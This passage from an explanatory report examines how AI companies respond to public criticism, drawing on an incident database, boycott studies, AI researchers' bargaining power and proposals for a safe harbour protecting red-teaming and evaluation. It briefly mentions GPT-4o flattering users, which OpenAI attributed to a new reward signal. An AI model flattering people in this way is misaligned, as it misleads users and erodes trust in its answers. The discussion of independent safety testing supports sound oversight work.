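| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4 |

Companies that made or sold AI issued statements in 489 incidents, changed a design in 109 and discontinued something in 39. The actual gap between statements and changes may be smaller, because a company can improve a product without telling anyone, as Face++ did after the Gender Shades audit.

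The researchers also read the incidents and judged that 671 (63 percent) had led to something more tangible than words. That figure includes serious investigations, refunds and staff changes, so although it is much more encouraging than the table, it doesn't show how often companies changed their products.

### How far to trust the counts

Sorting every incident by hand into ten kinds of response would have taken too long, so the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. It used each incident's summary and linked news articles to list who had done what, then identified whether each kind of response was present and who had started it, with evidence from the text. In a check of 200 incidents, 20 for each kind of response, the model matched human judgements about the response 87 percent of the time and about who had started it 79 percent of the time.

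Ten of those 20 incidents had the response and ten did not, but most responses were much rarer in the full database, so the accuracy figures are hard to apply to the totals. For discontinuation, the model got 17 of the 20 right. If all three errors were missed cases, it found only seven in every ten, and the true total would be about 67 instead of 47. If all three were false alarms among ten cases it had flagged, the true total would be about 33. Discontinuation was rare either way, at roughly 3 to 6 percent of incidents, but small differences between rows of the table may not be meaningful.

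The paper also gives two different figures, 28 and 22 percent, for the share of incidents that led to broader reforms such as new designs or laws, so the counts for single responses are safer to use.

### Did outcry lead to change?

Xiao and colleagues do not report whether companies changed their products more often after a public outcry. They counted each response separately, so the 95 incidents with an outcry could include most of the 112 design changes or none. The 4 percent figure is therefore not the success rate of criticism, and neither is the higher figure from dividing 47 discontinuations by 95 outcries.

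Their definition of outcry is also narrower than informal public criticism. The model counted an outcry only when the text explicitly described something like a protest, a petition or a backlash on social media. A critical news article did not count by itself, and a researcher's audit would probably fall under investigations. Many of the incidents also involved no product that a company could usefully withdraw. In one, police arrested a Massachusetts man for using AI tools to impersonate a victim and make fake nude images of them. In another, a German magazine dismissed its editor-in-chief for publishing an AI-generated interview.

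Researchers could still use the database for a better test by comparing incidents of similar severity with and without an outcry, to see whether companies changed more products when there was one. Some doubt would remain, because faults that are easy to understand may both anger more people and be easier to fix. The retest of face analysis software came closer to such a test by comparing companies that critics had named with two they had not, but it covered only five companies.

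### What makes a boycott work

Research on boycotts provides more evidence about publicity, because it has measured outcomes and media coverage in the same disputes. But a boycott is more forceful than most criticism of AI products, because its organisers ask customers to leave. It combines what Hirschman called voice (complaining) with exit (leaving).

*A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) analysed boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. Of the 144 companies, 53 (37 percent) conceded, according to a summary from King's business school quoted in NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective But Not For the Reason You Think*. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention, and this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales made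 no statistically significant difference.

The typical boycott has little effect on sales, King said in Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017). People who denounce a company often keep buying from it, and others were never its customers. Animal rights activists who boycott KFC, for example, probably did not eat much fried chicken before. If boycotts can succeed without reducing sales, critics of an AI product may also succeed without being its customers, provided they can damage the company's reputation.

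King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011), a later study, looked at how boycotts gain attention and hurt share prices. According to Kellogg School of Management's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011), the study covered 133 boycotts against 177 companies. The companies' share prices fell by an average of half a percent after the announcement, and by a further 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage if the boycott continued. A company worth $100 billion would lose $500 million in value at first, then about $700 million for each day of coverage. Falling share prices could put pressure on Google, Meta or Microsoft, but not directly on OpenAI or xAI, whose shares did not trade publicly during their disputes in 2025.

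About 25 percent of the boycotts in the later study won a concession, while 37 percent of the companies in the first study conceded. Neither figure applies to complaints in general, because every boycott in both studies had already appeared in a national newspaper. Coverage may also partly reflect the strength of the case, since journalists probably write more about boycotts with clear evidence and a sympathetic cause. Companies might have found these boycotts harder to resist even without the coverage.

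### Does the boycott research fit AI disputes?

King's findings fit several of the AI disputes. A government panel had just criticised Microsoft's security when researchers attacked Recall, and Meta had faced years of complaints about misinformation before it released Galactica. Both companies quickly gave way over their new products. King also found that formal organisations, public demonstrations and celebrity endorsements brought more coverage. The campaign against Meta's Muse Image included an actors' union, a talent agency and a well-known actor, and Meta withdrew the function in three days.

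Companies with excellent reputations were partly protected at first from a fall in their share price, but boycotts against them attracted 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts against companies that did not appear in *Fortune* magazine's ranking of admired firms. King therefore advised admired companies to concede early. This is consistent with the finding that a declining reputation makes concessions more likely, because only companies that had a good reputation can lose it.

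xAI fits less well, because it restricted Grok only after governments had begun to act, despite worldwide coverage of the pictures. King's work allows for this. A summary of his research by the Scholars Strategy Network (2013) warned that campaigns against companies depend on media coverage and are easy to water down, and that governments and campaigners achieve more together.

A small concession can lead to a larger one. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* describes a study by King and others of 300 large American corporations, chosen at random. The companies that activists targeted most often were also the most likely to make initial responses that led to wider reforms over time. This is a reason not to dismiss every surface fix, although Google's block on the word "gorilla" was still in place eight years later. It also suggests that critics should keep asking after the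 first concession, whereas most people who complained about Twitter's cropping tweeted about it only once.

Publicity may also have less effect as complaints multiply. In 2017 King had never seen so many boycotts announced in so short a time, and he wondered whether people could still pay attention to any one controversy for long. He suggested that some companies might do better to wait. A company that releases a new AI model every few months could reasonably hope that criticism of one model will soon shift to the next.

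### Researchers as scarce employees

Some critics can threaten a company with more than bad publicity because it needs them as employees. In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) argued that AI researchers had unusual bargaining power because companies were competing to hire a small number of them. People with little experience in the field could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. If researchers left over an ethical objection, their employer would struggle to replace them. They also went to the same conferences and shared many values, which made it easier for them to act together.

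The best example in 2018 was the protest by Google employees against Project Maven, a US military programme that used Google's AI. About 3,000 of them signed a letter against it in April, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. Researchers also put pressure on organisations that did not employ them. That year, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons.

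Belfield thought this power might not last without effort. Universities were training more AI specialists, newcomers might not share the older researchers' values, and few technology workers belonged to a union. Many had signed agreements that limited what they could say in public, even after leaving. Employees also had to fight each project separately, which two Google workers called "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

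Later events support the theory only in part. In *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, Reis (2025) writes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened, and cites informal reports that large AI companies now do more military work with less opposition from staff. The paper is an argument for more activism and contains no new measurements, but Google's actions are consistent with its claim. The company kept a cloud computing contract with Israel despite employees' objections, and in April 2024 it dismissed dozens of workers after sit-ins at its offices. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the promise not to build weapons, which had been part of its response to the Maven protest.

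Employees can still force a company to change course when nearly all of them agree and have somewhere else to work. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Employees seldom unite like this over an objection to a product. In this case they were defending their chief executive, and many also had shares in the company to protect.

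The scarcity of researchers probably helped some of the outside critics too. Those who criticized Galactica and Claude Fable 5 belonged to the community from which Meta and Anthropic recruit, and both companies gave way in about two days. The same advantage did not move Amazon in 2019, when researchers signed a letter asking it to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Some of them worked for Amazon's competitors and had no Amazon jobs to leave. This kind of bargaining power seems to work best when the employer needs the people who are complaining and can satisfy them without giving up much.

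### What critics risk

Employees who criticise their own company can lose their jobs. In December 2020 Google pushed out Timnit Gebru, who had worked on the Gender Shades audit, during a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google described her departure as a resignation. Outsiders face less risk of this, but a company can still take away the access they need for their work.

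*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited many of the requests that a safety test requires. To test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, and the company's monitoring may treat the question as misuse. Companies had already suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Researchers also feared lawsuits for breaking the terms of service.

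Companies have more control over tests of chatbots than over tests of older products. Anyone can use a search engine without an account, and many social media posts are public. Most leading chatbots require an account, and their answers are private. The Delft researchers could examine about two million of Grok's conversations because Grok had replied in public on X, but they could not have collected ChatGPT's conversations in the same way.

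The risk of losing an account can change which faults the public hears about. Longpre and colleagues reported that some researchers chose milder subjects to avoid trouble, or shared their most sensitive findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, so it can't show how common this was. Such caution is plausible, though, because a suspended researcher may lose access needed for several other projects.

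Some companies offer approved researchers special access, but this can make critics dependent on the company they are studying. Longpre and colleagues noted a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its programmes, and said that companies might favour researchers who shared their values. They also thought the programmes had too little funding. Free access or a grant doesn't make a finding false, but a researcher who hopes to renew it has a reason to be cautious, and the company can quietly reject people whose questions it dislikes.

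### A safe harbour for testing

To reduce these risks, Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies adopt a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. A company would agree not to sue researchers who follow its published rules for testing and reporting faults (the legal part), and not to suspend their accounts for such work (the technical part). Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is of little use to someone who has lost access to the product.

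The idea comes from computer security, where many companies publish rules for outsiders who look for flaws. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from closing a researcher's account, and it concerns security flaws, while a researcher may want to study bias or dangerous advice.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofit groups could vet people and authorise their accounts, so that companies would not choose their own examiners. Alternatively, a company could suspend a suspicious account but give its owner a clear explanation and a fair appeal. An appeal would suit ordinary users better than vetting. Most participants in the everyday algorithm audit of Twitter's cropping had no institution to vouch for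 them, and they could not have waited for approval before posting a picture.

The safe harbour would protect people who test a product, but it would not make the company act on what they find. It would also leave much of the product hidden from them. An outsider with a protected account could have measured how often GPT-4o flattered people, but could not have found the new reward signal that OpenAI blamed for the flattery.

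### Reporting flaws to everyone affected

Researchers also have to decide where to send a finding. Several companies may sell models with the same weakness because they use similar methods and data. If a researcher tells only one of them, the others' users remain exposed, but publishing the details immediately may help attackers.

In 2025 a group that included several of the safe harbour's supporters proposed a shared system for reporting AI flaws. Researchers would describe each flaw, and how to reproduce it, on a standard form. Companies would accept reports about all kinds of flaws, not only security flaws. A central body would pass each report to every developer that might have the same problem. Without such a system, Buolamwini had to contact three companies herself. A shared report might have warned Facebook about the error in Google Photos long before Facebook made a similar one.

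Such a system would carry a risk for critics, however. The studies of algorithms and boycotts both suggest that companies respond more readily to public complaints, and a private report removes that pressure. An approaching publication date, like the one the face analysis companies faced after Buolamwini's notice, can restore some of it.

Companies had adopted parts of these proposals by 2026. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a safe harbour. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most powerful models. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing people's private data. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed this chapter, while Meta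 refused to sign the code.

The protection is narrower than Longpre and colleagues wanted. Each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, which makes favouritism possible, and the chapter deals mainly with large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It would probably not protect someone who noticed that a chatbot had begun to flatter people or that a photo app had mislabelled a friend.
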